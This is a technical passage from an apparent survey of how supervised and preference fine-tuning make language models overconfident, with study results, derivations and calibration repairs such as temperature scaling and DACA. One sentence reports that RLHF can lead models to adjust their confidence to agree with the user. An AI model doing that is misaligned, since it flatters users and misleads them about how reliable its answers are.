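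The fine-tuned models already tended to answer with a letter, so they did not have this problem. They were overconfident with and without examples. When He and colleagues wrote the prompt as a conversation, examples changed the fine-tuned models' calibration much as they changed the base models', but the fine-tuned models were still overconfident.

Only part of this is evidence about preference fine-tuning. Llama-2-Chat went through both SFT and RLHF, but Vicuna went through only SFT, on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna's higher ECE therefore shows that a model can lose calibration without any training on preferences.

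### Which stage does the damage

He et al. followed two 7-billion-parameter models through each stage of fine-tuning, testing them on MMLU without examples in the prompt. The Llama model's confidence rose during SFT and again during RLHF with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The Mistral model's confidence stayed the same during SFT and rose sharply during DPO. The SFT version of the Mistral model was the only fine-tuned model in the paper that kept its base model's calibration. Neither training set contained much of the knowledge that MMLU tests, so training provided little basis for higher confidence.

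Zhu and colleagues examined SFT more closely, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and the same three tasks as in their Pythia experiments. They trained the model on either Alpaca or OpenAssistant, two sets of instructions and responses. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's 52,000 examples, starting from 175 tasks written by people. Thousands of volunteers wrote the examples in OpenAssistant, and Zhu and colleagues used about 11,000 of them. They compared the two sets at equal size and trained for three epochs. Accuracy remained fairly stable, so most of the change in ECE came from confidence.

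SFT generally harmed calibration, and the harm grew with more epochs. Training on Alpaca did more harm than training on OpenAssistant. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one epoch, perhaps because it had learned to follow the question format, but its ECE then rose quickly. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its examples are so similar. They call this mostly intuition, although they also found that Alpaca's responses were more tightly clustered in meaning. The two datasets differ in other ways, including who wrote them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity.

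Calibration also depended on how many weights were trained. Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The LoRA models were better calibrated on all three tasks than the models with all weights trained. Further epochs often raised the LoRA models' ECE by only about 0.001, while the other models' calibration became visibly worse with each epoch.

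RLHF, by contrast, did no significant further harm to calibration in their experiment, even after three epochs. This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, because three epochs on Alpaca had already worsened the model's calibration before RLHF began, and the RLHF training used LoRA, which had limited the harm in the SFT experiments. GPT-4 also ranked the training responses, so the reward did not come directly from human judgements. He et al. found that PPO raised the confidence of a LLaMA model of the same size. LoRA may explain the difference, but neither paper tests this.

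In another case, reported in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), SFT reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. The effect of SFT on calibration therefore varies. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the result depends heavily on what the examples teach and how long the training lasts. In the same paper, DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable. The DPO result is consistent with the sharp rise in confidence in the Mistral model.

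### Training that raises accuracy and confidence together

ECE can fall during preference fine-tuning even when a model's confidence rises. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) measured the confidence that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stated in its replies after SFT and after PPO. The model answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning. The last column of the table adds ECE to accuracy, which gives the average stated confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level and an upper limit on it otherwise.

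| Test | Reply | Accuracy, SFT → PPO | ECE, SFT → PPO | Accuracy + ECE, SFT → PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | Direct | 0.122 → 0.110 | 0.861 → 0.884 | 0.983 → 0.994 |
| Mathematical word problems | With reasoning | 0.548 → 0.739 | 0.437 → 0.257 | 0.985 → 0.996 |
| Science questions | Direct | 0.873 → 0.911 | 0.093 → 0.068 | 0.966 → 0.979 |
| Science questions | With reasoning | 0.856 → 0.879 | 0.094 → 0.086 | 0.950 → 0.965 |
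| Common-sense questions | Direct | 0.718 → 0.764 | 0.208 → 0.173 | 0.926 → 0.937 |
| Common-sense questions | With reasoning | 0.710 → 0.736 | 0.193 → 0.177 | 0.903 → 0.913 |

ECE fell in five of the six comparisons. The model's stated confidence apparently rose by 1 to 1.5 points in all six, and ECE fell only where accuracy rose by more than that, so the model does not seem to have become more cautious. On word problems with reasoning, for example, accuracy rose by 19 points while the model still stated almost complete certainty. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.68 in every comparison, both before and after PPO, so stated confidence was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

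The result also depended on how the researchers ran PPO. In the same set of results, a second version of PPO training gave a higher ECE than SFT in five of the six comparisons.

### The contrary result for Qwen3

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that post-training improved calibration. They tested 80 language models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 models. The post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC across model sizes and for three measures of confidence.

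None of the three measures was the probability of an answer letter. The models wrote a short chain of reasoning before answering, and Tao and colleagues then estimated confidence from

- the average probability of all the tokens in the response
- a number that the model gave for its uncertainty
- hedging words such as "probably" and "might", which a separate language model read and scored.

The first measure is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so unlike a letter probability, it can depend far more on the wording of a long response than on the answer. Suppose a response has 99 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, followed by an answer letter. Lowering the letter's probability from 0.99 to 0.50 lowers the measure only from 0.950 to 0.944.

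The studies therefore did not measure the same thing:

| Study | Source of confidence | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probabilities of the option letters | Higher ECE |
| He and colleagues | Probability of the answer letter | Higher ECE in every model |
| Zhu and colleagues | Probability of the next token or answer letter | Generally higher ECE after SFT, with no significant further rise after RLHF |
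| *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* | Stated number | Lower ECE in most tests with one version of PPO, higher with another |
| Tao and colleagues | Whole response, stated number or hedging words | Lower ECE and higher AUROC |

These results do not directly conflict, because a model can be well calibrated on one measure and overconfident on another. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe a model that is told in its prompt that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model can state that probability correctly when asked, but when it simulates tosses, the probabilities it assigns to heads and tails do not match it. Similarly, a post-trained Qwen3 model could express doubt well in words and still put too much probability on one answer letter. Testing this would require letter probabilities from both versions of Qwen3.

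The test also put the base models at a disadvantage. It required reasoning, an answer and an uncertainty score in a fixed format, and base models have not been trained specifically to follow such instructions. Tao and colleagues excluded replies that did not fit the format. They also noticed that small models often did not follow the instructions or gave no sign of their uncertainty, and that the judging model tended to score such replies as highly uncertain. Because many of these replies were wrong, the small models' hedging scores looked more informative than they were.

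If post-training made Qwen3 more accurate without changing its confidence much, ECE would fall as it did for Llama 3, but that alone would not explain the higher AUROC. The Qwen3 result is therefore reasonable evidence that post-training can make a model's expressed uncertainty more informative, though some of the gain may come from better instruction-following. It is not evidence that letter probabilities stay calibrated after post-training. Tao and colleagues write that their finding agrees with the earlier work of Zhu and colleagues, but that work found that instruction tuning generally made calibration worse.

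Turning on the optional extended reasoning mode in post-trained Qwen3 models consistently improved their calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

Which measure matters depends on who uses it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users, and software agents that act on a model's replies, normally see only the text. For them, stated confidence and hedging matter more than token probabilities. A developer who wants to send uncertain answers to a human reviewer may have access to token probabilities. For this purpose, the losses in GPT-4 and Llama-2-Chat are more relevant than the improvement in Qwen3.

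### Missing figures for newer models

OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4's confidence with how often it was right. Hu and colleagues surveyed the reports that accompanied major releases after GPT-4 and found that none included a calibration measure, though some gave accuracy on short factual questions. Their survey covers OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5, Claude models from 3 to 4.6, Gemini models up to 3 Pro, and models from Meta, DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, Cohere and Moonshot.

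Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reached the same result in a smaller review that also included Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Neither review covers models released in autumn 2026.

The missing figures do not mean that calibration has become worse, and developers may measure it without publishing the results. But outsiders usually cannot repeat the GPT-4 comparison on a closed model, because they have no access to its base version. They can measure the released model's calibration, but not how much post-training changed it.

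The available outside tests suggest that overconfidence remained common in 2024 and 2025. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave a confidence of 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. Even if most of those answers are right, their identical scores don't help a user choose which to check first. Tao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as highly accurate but poorly calibrated. They found better uncertainty estimates in a large Qwen3 model that was less accurate.

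According to Hu and colleagues, every model in the original study of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, also stated more confidence than its accuracy justified. They name the leaderboard of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, as one of the few recent efforts to track calibration as well as accuracy. But the leaderboard's figures describe finished models. To measure the effect of post-training on a current closed model, its developer would have to test the base version too, as OpenAI did in 2023.

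## Why pretraining gives calibration and preference training removes it

Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities equal the true ones. Language models remain far from that minimum, yet pretrained ones are often well calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model can be calibrated without making the best possible predictions, as long as remapping its output probabilities would not lower its loss.

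### Local loss optimality

Suppose a model gives many answers at a confidence of 0.9 and 75% of them are right. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.75 lowers the average log loss on those answers from 0.655 to 0.562. The replacement uses only the model's output and requires no further knowledge of the questions.

Write $f(x)$ for the probability a model gives to the outcome $y = 1$ on input $x$, and $\kappa$ for any function that replaces one probability with another. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for a strictly proper loss $\ell$, the model is perfectly calibrated exactly when

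$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))] \quad \text{for every } \kappa.$$

If a model is calibrated, the outcome occurs with frequency $v$ among inputs where the model outputs $v$. On those inputs, predicting $v$ minimizes a proper loss, so replacing $v$ with another value cannot lower the loss. If the model is miscalibrated, replacing each output with the true frequency for that output lowers the loss. A model satisfies local loss optimality when no such replacement lowers its loss. Local loss optimality guarantees calibration but not skill, since a forecaster who always states the base rate satisfies it.

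Neural networks cannot easily represent a $\kappa$ with sudden jumps, so the researchers also prove a version for smooth adjustments, in which the change $\kappa(v) - v$ varies no faster than $v$ does. Let $G$ be the largest reduction in squared loss that such an adjustment can achieve, and let $S$ be the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that uses smooth weights instead of bins. Then

$$S^2 \le G \le 2S.$$

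For example, if no smooth adjustment of the predictions can lower the squared loss by more than 0.0004, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.02. A similar result holds for cross-entropy when the adjustment applies to the logits.

Training on a proper loss does not guarantee local optimality. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic regression. One class has values of $x$ spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 in the overlap and 1 above 1, but logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve. The best curve gives about 0.79 at $x = 0.9$, where the true probability is 0.5, and about 0.83 at $x = 1.1$, where it is 1. Adjusting the outputs would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot represent the adjustment.

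A deep network can represent many such adjustments with a few extra layers. If one of them would clearly lower the loss, further training would probably find it, or the developers would add a layer and train again. The researchers present these arguments as heuristics and have a proof only for an idealized training method that finds the global minimum of the squared loss plus a complexity penalty.

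The condition also concerns the loss on new data. Temperature scaling lowered the test loss of the overconfident 2017 image classifiers, which means they were not locally optimal on new data. Large language models are often trained on most of their text only once, so their training loss and test loss stay close. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated language models, the log loss barely fell, which is direct evidence that little easy improvement remained.

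### From tokens to the meaning of answers

This argument covers the next token, but a user cares whether the answer is right, however the model words it. Researchers at Apple extended the argument to meaning in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those that gave the same answer. If 35 of the 50 say, in any wording, that the capital of France is Paris, the model's semantic confidence is 0.70. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 0.70, and likewise at other confidence levels.

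Suppose it is right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its loss by reducing the total probability of all the responses that give its most common answer from 0.7 to 0.6. But a language model chooses one token at a time, so it would have to make this change through its token probabilities. Let $c$ be the old confidence, $c'$ the new one, and $g_t$ the chance that a response starting with token $t$ ends in the most common answer. The new probability of the first token is

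$$p'(t) = p(t)\left[g_t\,\frac{c'}{c} + (1 - g_t)\,\frac{1 - c'}{1 - c}\right].$$

If the response starts with "Paris", $g_t$ is 1 and the token's probability is multiplied by 0.86. If it starts with "Rome", $g_t$ is 0 and the probability is multiplied by 1.33. If it starts with "The", which leaves the answer as uncertain as before, $g_t$ is 0.7 and the probability stays the same. To make this adjustment, the model must be able to estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to give each answer.

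The full argument has three steps with different levels of support:

1. Semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss. The researchers prove this.
2. If a model can estimate the chance of reaching its most common answer at every point in a response, a small addition to the network can make the adjustment. They prove this too, but the proof does not show that training would find the addition.
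3. Pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment unmade. This is a conjecture, supported by a theorem about a simpler setting.

The argument implies that base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on a reward, or when a model has to reason before it can predict its answer.

The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models from several families with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This held at every model size and for both mathematics and factual questions.

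Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. In the clearest comparison, which followed one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model through SFT and then DPO, the DPO version was much worse calibrated than the base and SFT versions. He and colleagues found the same pattern in the answer-letter probabilities of a Mistral model, so it does not depend on whether confidence is measured their way or the Apple researchers' way. But both comparisons cover only the Mistral family.

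Even base models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, because they were underconfident. On grade-school word problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the sampled solutions reached other answers. If 30 of 50 solutions agree, the semantic confidence is 0.6, even if the majority answer is right 98% of the time. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

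To test the explanation, the researchers trained a small LoRA adapter on each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give. Calibration was worse where the adapter predicted the answers poorly. This supports the explanation, but nearly all the poor predictions came from models that reasoned step by step, so the correlation adds little evidence beyond the difference between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning. It also comes from a single dataset.

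### Fine-tuning on facts the model already knows

SFT uses a proper loss but can still harm calibration, so reward training cannot be the only cause of overconfidence. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, trace part of the harm to training examples that the model could already answer. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on six equal-sized sets of science questions, each with a different share of facts the model already knew. ECE rose with that share, on the same kind of question and on two other tests.

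When a model was trained only on known facts, its accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept growing. Accuracy and confidence rose together in a model trained only on unknown facts. After 600 steps, the model trained on known facts was also worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.85 for the other model.

This is the same overfitting that made the 2017 image classifiers overconfident. The classifiers reached that stage late in training, but a pretrained language model begins fine-tuning at that stage for every fact it already knows. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of these facts from the fine-tuning data, calibration improved on one dataset and worsened on another, so removing known facts is not a reliable remedy.

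### What reward training optimizes

Reward training replaces the proper loss with a different objective. In RLHF, the model $\pi$ should produce responses $y$ with a high reward $r(y)$ while staying close to the model $\pi_0$ from which training started. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. To find the best model, define

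$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence from $\pi^*$, which is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. The best model therefore multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. In theory, DPO has the same optimum.

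Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, the reward for A is higher by 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. The odds of A rise from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^2 \approx 11.1$, and its probability to 0.92. The probability would be 0.80 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.99997 with $\beta = 0.1$.

Whether the higher confidence is justified depends on how well the reward tracks the right answer. Suppose the starting model is calibrated, so that A is right on 60% of such questions. If the reward is always higher for A, accuracy stays at 60% while confidence rises to 92%. If the reward is instead always higher for the right answer, the trained model is right every time but has an average confidence of about 88%, so it is underconfident.

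The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which new evidence multiplies the odds. Here the reward multiplies the odds by 7.4, which would be correct if the reward favoured the right answer about 88% of the time, independently of the starting model's preference. But the objective doesn't match $\beta$ to the reward's accuracy, because developers choose $\beta$ for other reasons.

The usual values of $\beta$ are much too low for calibration. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put them between 0.01 and 0.1. A standard reward model sets the difference in reward between two responses to the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 80% of raters prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, training in effect counts this evidence ten times, which raises the odds to the tenth power. A model that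 started with equal probabilities would then produce A 99.9999% of the time.

Training usually stops well before this optimum, so the formula gives the direction of the change but not its size. Slocum and colleagues tested the direction by splitting the KL penalty into two parts, one that keeps responses plausible under the starting model and one that keeps them varied. On two multiple-choice tests, ordinary DPO made a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model less calibrated than its SFT starting point. Giving more weight to the part that keeps responses varied made the model better calibrated than the starting point, with similar accuracy. This is good evidence that the sharpening itself causes much of the harm, though it comes from a single model.

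A perfect reward would not solve the problem. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward equals the improper linear score, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that maximizing expected reward, and not only faulty rewards, makes models concentrate on a few outputs.

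Users often want a model to concentrate on the best answer. If A is 80% likely to be right, an assistant should answer A every time, not four times out of five. After reward training, the probability of an answer's letter describes how often the model will choose that answer, which need not match how likely the answer is to be right. The model may still be able to express its uncertainty another way, such as by stating its confidence as a number.

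### When one temperature can undo the change

In one special case, reward training has exactly the same effect as a lower temperature. Suppose the reward rises in proportion to the log probability under the starting model, so that $r(y) = a \ln \pi_0(y) + b$ with the same positive $a$ for every question. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1 + a/\beta}.$$

For a one-letter answer, this multiplies all the differences between logits by $1 + a/\beta$, and dividing the logits by the same number restores the original probabilities. With any other reward, no single temperature restores them on every question. The table shows four questions with two possible answers and $\beta = 0.5$. The last column shows the result of dividing the logits by 5.93, the temperature that corrects the first question.

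| Starting probability of A | Reward of A minus reward of B | After training | After temperature correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.60 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

The correction makes the second and third answers too uncertain. On the last question, training has reversed the order of the answers, and changing the temperature cannot restore the original order.

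A single temperature of 2.5 corrected most of the error in Anthropic's RLHF models, which suggests that reward and starting probability mostly rose together on those three tests. This is plausible because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, so answers with a high pretrained probability may also get higher reward scores. The correction is weaker evidence than exact recovery of the original probabilities would be, because a temperature can fix average confidence without restoring the probabilities on each question.

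Longer responses are also difficult because the optimum changes the probability of whole responses, while ordinary temperature scaling changes the probabilities of each token separately. When Slocum and colleagues raised the token temperature of a DPO model to 1.4, some of its short stories broke down into fragments of words and code.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute overconfidence to preference collapse. This happens when a model favours the preferred response $y_w$ over the rejected response $y_l$ more strongly than people do:

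$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)} > P(\text{people prefer } y_w \text{ to } y_l)$$

They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. The preference-tuned models they tested had ECEs between 14.22% and 20.10%.

This is closely related to the sharpening in the formula, but the ECE figures alone do not show that collapse on pairs of responses causes overconfidence about answer letters. Even a model that matched people's preferences could still be miscalibrated. If 80% of raters prefer one answer to a factual question, and answers with that level of support are right 95% of the time, a model that gives the answer a probability of 0.8 matches the raters but is underconfident that the answer is right.

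An earlier analysis, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), traces the collapse to the starting model. If that model gives one of two responses a probability of 0.99 and both receive equal reward, the trained model still gives it 0.99, even if people are evenly divided. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same broad family does not remove this bias. The bias suppresses minority views on matters of opinion, but it is a less likely cause of overconfidence on factual questions than a low $\beta$, because the starting probabilities for those questions are often well calibrated and keeping them would preserve calibration.

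### Rewards for sounding confident

Reward models may also give higher scores to confident wording. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that if the base model's confident responses are more often correct, the reward model could learn to reward confidence itself, and training would then make all responses sound more confident.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested reward models for this bias by adding random confidence scores to the responses in nearly 3,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse response. The table shows results for ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3.

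| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Better and worse response, no confidence scores | Better response scored higher in 92% of pairs |
| Same good response with high or low confidence | High confidence scored higher in 97% |
| Same poor response with high or low confidence | High confidence scored higher in 87% |
| Better response with low confidence, worse one with high confidence | Better response scored higher in only 41% |

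The bias was weaker in a DPO model, which assigns an implicit reward to each response. The model gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward in about 60% of comparisons between otherwise identical responses.

To see whether the bias affects trained models, the researchers trained a reward model further to reward high confidence on good responses and low confidence on poor ones. They then ran PPO with the original and the corrected reward models on the same prompts. The corrected reward model led to a lower ECE in all 24 combinations of language model, test and answer style. A second remedy leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts the reward during training, so that stating high confidence raises the reward only when the response scores above a running average.

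These results are strong evidence that the reward influences stated confidence, but weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF worsens calibration, because standard PPO raised ECE above the SFT level in only 11 of the 24 combinations. A reward for confident wording also cannot directly explain overconfidence in the probabilities of answer letters, because a single letter cannot be worded more or less confidently.

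It is less clear whether the bias begins with human raters. A rater who cannot check two answers may choose the firm one because it seems more helpful than the hedged one. The tests of reward models fit this explanation, but they do not measure what raters do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also note that RLHF can lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user, and that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. This scoring encourages developers to train models that guess, but it does not by itself determine how confident the guesses sound.

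### Answers presented as the model's own

The chat format is another possible cause, because most tests of fine-tuned models use it and most tests of base models do not. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of the format from the effect of the training by testing six models on MMLU in three ways. It measured ECE, in percent, from the probabilities of all four answer letters.

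| Model | Base | Fine-tuned, plain prompt | Fine-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.64 | 11.76 | 16.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.72 | 7.96 | 10.87 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.25 | 23.95 | 24.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.97 | 11.34 | 13.73 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.19 | 38.35 | 42.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.28 | 22.26 | 24.53 |

On average, fine-tuning added 13.1 points and the chat format another 2.7, so most of the harm to calibration came from fine-tuning. The comparison does not separate SFT from preference fine-tuning. It does include the letter probabilities missing from Tao and colleagues' study of Qwen3, and measured by these probabilities, both Qwen3 models became clearly worse calibrated.

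The chat format has a larger effect when a model judges a complete answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's own turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 15.8 points when measured with P(True), 18.1 with a stated percentage and 26.8 with a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

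They did this for all four options of every question, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers placed in its turn. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total ranged from 135% to 243% when the answers came from the user, and from 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

A tendency to agree with users would have produced the opposite result. The researchers suggest instead that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it had good reason to give. They found the same pattern on word problems, common misconceptions and questions without listed options. With GPT-5.2, the difference on MMLU was between 7.6 and 22.2 points.

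Presenting the model's answer as if it came from the user reduced ECE on MMLU by 10 to 26 points on average, without retraining. But this does not show that preference training created the effect, because the comparison included only fine-tuned models. The effect also cannot explain most of the calibration loss in letter probabilities, which was already large without the chat format and before the model had given any answer to judge.

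## Repairs that leave the model unchanged

A single temperature can repair a preference-tuned model's calibration if training has enlarged all its logits by about the same factor. A temperature of 2.5 removed most of the calibration error in Anthropic's early RLHF models, and the method still works for some newer models. In an early version of *DiCal*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used labelled MMLU questions to fit one temperature to a post-trained Llama 3.1 8B model, which reduced its ECE from 10.8% to 1.5%.

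Developers often can't do this. The model may be much more overconfident on some inputs than on others, or the task may have no labelled answers. The provider may withhold the token probabilities. The answers may also be free text, with no list of options to compare.

### Overconfidence that differs between inputs

A single temperature cannot correct confidence for both groups when two groups of questions get the same logits but differ in accuracy, as with the daytime and night-time photographs. For example, a tuned model might be equally confident on history and law questions but answer the history questions correctly much more often.

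Fitting one temperature per subject solves this if someone has labelled answers in every subject and knows which subject each new question belongs to. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead adds a small network that predicts a separate temperature for each token from the model's hidden states, the numbers computed between its layers. Hidden states can differ between a history question and a law question even when the final logits are identical. Like ordinary temperature scaling, this method leaves the model's preferred token unchanged.

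Xie and colleagues fit the added network on an ordinary SFT dataset, so they need no labelled questions from the target task. On three benchmarks, they report calibration 10% to 50% better than with earlier methods, without losing the performance gained from RLHF. SFT data are an imperfect substitute for labelled answers, though, because they show only which token the writer used, and a different word may be equally correct.

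### Borrowing calibration from the base model

A base model is often better calibrated than the chat model made from it, and running it on new questions requires no labels. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use it as the reference for fitting a temperature. Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), has four steps:

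1. Run the base model and the tuned model on unlabelled multiple-choice questions and record the probability each gives to every option.
2. Set aside the questions on which the two models choose different options.
3. On the remaining set $A$, find the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's probabilities $p$, where $z$ stands for the tuned model's logits:
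$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \sum_{x \in A} \sum_{i} p_i(x) \ln \frac{p_i(x)}{\text{softmax}(z(x)/T)_i}$$
4. Divide the tuned model's logits by $T^*$ on all new questions.

Luo and colleagues tested this on MMLU with a separate temperature for each of its 57 subjects. The table gives the average ECE across subjects, in percent.

| Tuned model | Uncorrected | Temperature fitted on labels | DACA |
|---|---|---|---|
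| Qwen3 8B | 16.4 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.7 | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 16.2 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.9 | 8.4 | 7.8 |

DACA did better than the labelled method for three of the four models, but the labelled method had only a small validation set in each subject, often a few dozen questions or fewer. The test sets are also small. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions in all, so a typical subject has a few hundred. When these are split into ten bins, chance gaps between confidence and accuracy can add several points to every figure. The large drops from the uncorrected models are real, but the differences between the last two columns are too small to show which method is better. With more labels, the order reverses, and DACA reached only 7.8% for the Llama 3.1 model that labelled temperature scaling brought to 1.5%.

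The base model does not have to come from the same developer. GPT-4o has no public base version, so Luo and colleagues used three small open base models to calibrate it on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0% with Gemma 3 12B, 7.8% with Qwen2.5 7B and 8.0% with Llama 3 8B. The better-calibrated base models gave slightly better results. The method still requires the answer-letter probabilities of the model being calibrated, which not every provider releases.

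DACA also worked after different kinds of post-training. Luo and colleagues tested it on three versions of a Llama 3.1 model, taken after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a checker decides whether each answer is right. On MedMCQA, the uncorrected ECE was 14.9% after SFT, rose to 25.1% after DPO and was almost unchanged after RLVR, at 25.2%. DACA reduced these errors to 4.6%, 5.4% and 6.0%.

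The paper also reports that accuracy rises among answers above any given confidence threshold. Most of this gain probably comes from fewer answers passing the threshold, because a single temperature barely changes how the answers rank by confidence.

### Why questions with disagreement are set aside

The base model's confidence applies to its own answer. When the tuned model chooses a different answer, the base model's low probability for that answer is a poor estimate of how often the tuned model is right, because the tuned model may have learned something in post-training.

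In a hypothetical example, the base model and the tuned model each answer the same 100 two-option questions. The base model gives every answer a confidence of 0.75 and gets 75 right, so it is calibrated. The tuned model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and gets 81 right. The two agree on 80 questions and get 68 of those right. On the other 20, the tuned model is right 13 times and the base model 7 times.

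| Questions used to fit the temperature | Temperature | Tuned model's new confidence | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 4.85 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| The 80 with agreement | 2.73 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Using every question makes an overconfident model underconfident by 16 points. Leaving out the disagreements reduces the error to 6 points.

A single disagreement between the two models can push the temperature to infinity. Suppose the base model gives the tuned model's answer a probability of 0.3 on a two-option question. No temperature can lower the tuned model's probability to 0.3, because dividing its logits never takes its preferred answer below 0.5. The closest match is therefore an infinite temperature. Luo and colleagues state this result for $K$ options, whenever the base model gives the tuned model's answer a probability below $1/K$.

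With more than two options, that condition is too broad. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, a paper by a different team, derive the exact one. Write $\bar z$ for the plain average of the tuned model's logits. The best temperature for a question is finite exactly when

$$\sum_i p_i z_i > \bar z,$$

that is, when the base model puts its probability on options that the tuned model scores above average. Suppose the tuned model's logits are 3, 2.9, 0 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 0.20, 0.78, 0.01 and 0.01. The models disagree, and the base model gives the tuned model's answer less than a quarter. But the weighted average is 2.86 and the plain average 1.48, so the best temperature is finite, at about 0.85. The two models nearly agree that the answer is one of the first two options, and such a question does no harm to the fit.

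### Using the disagreements

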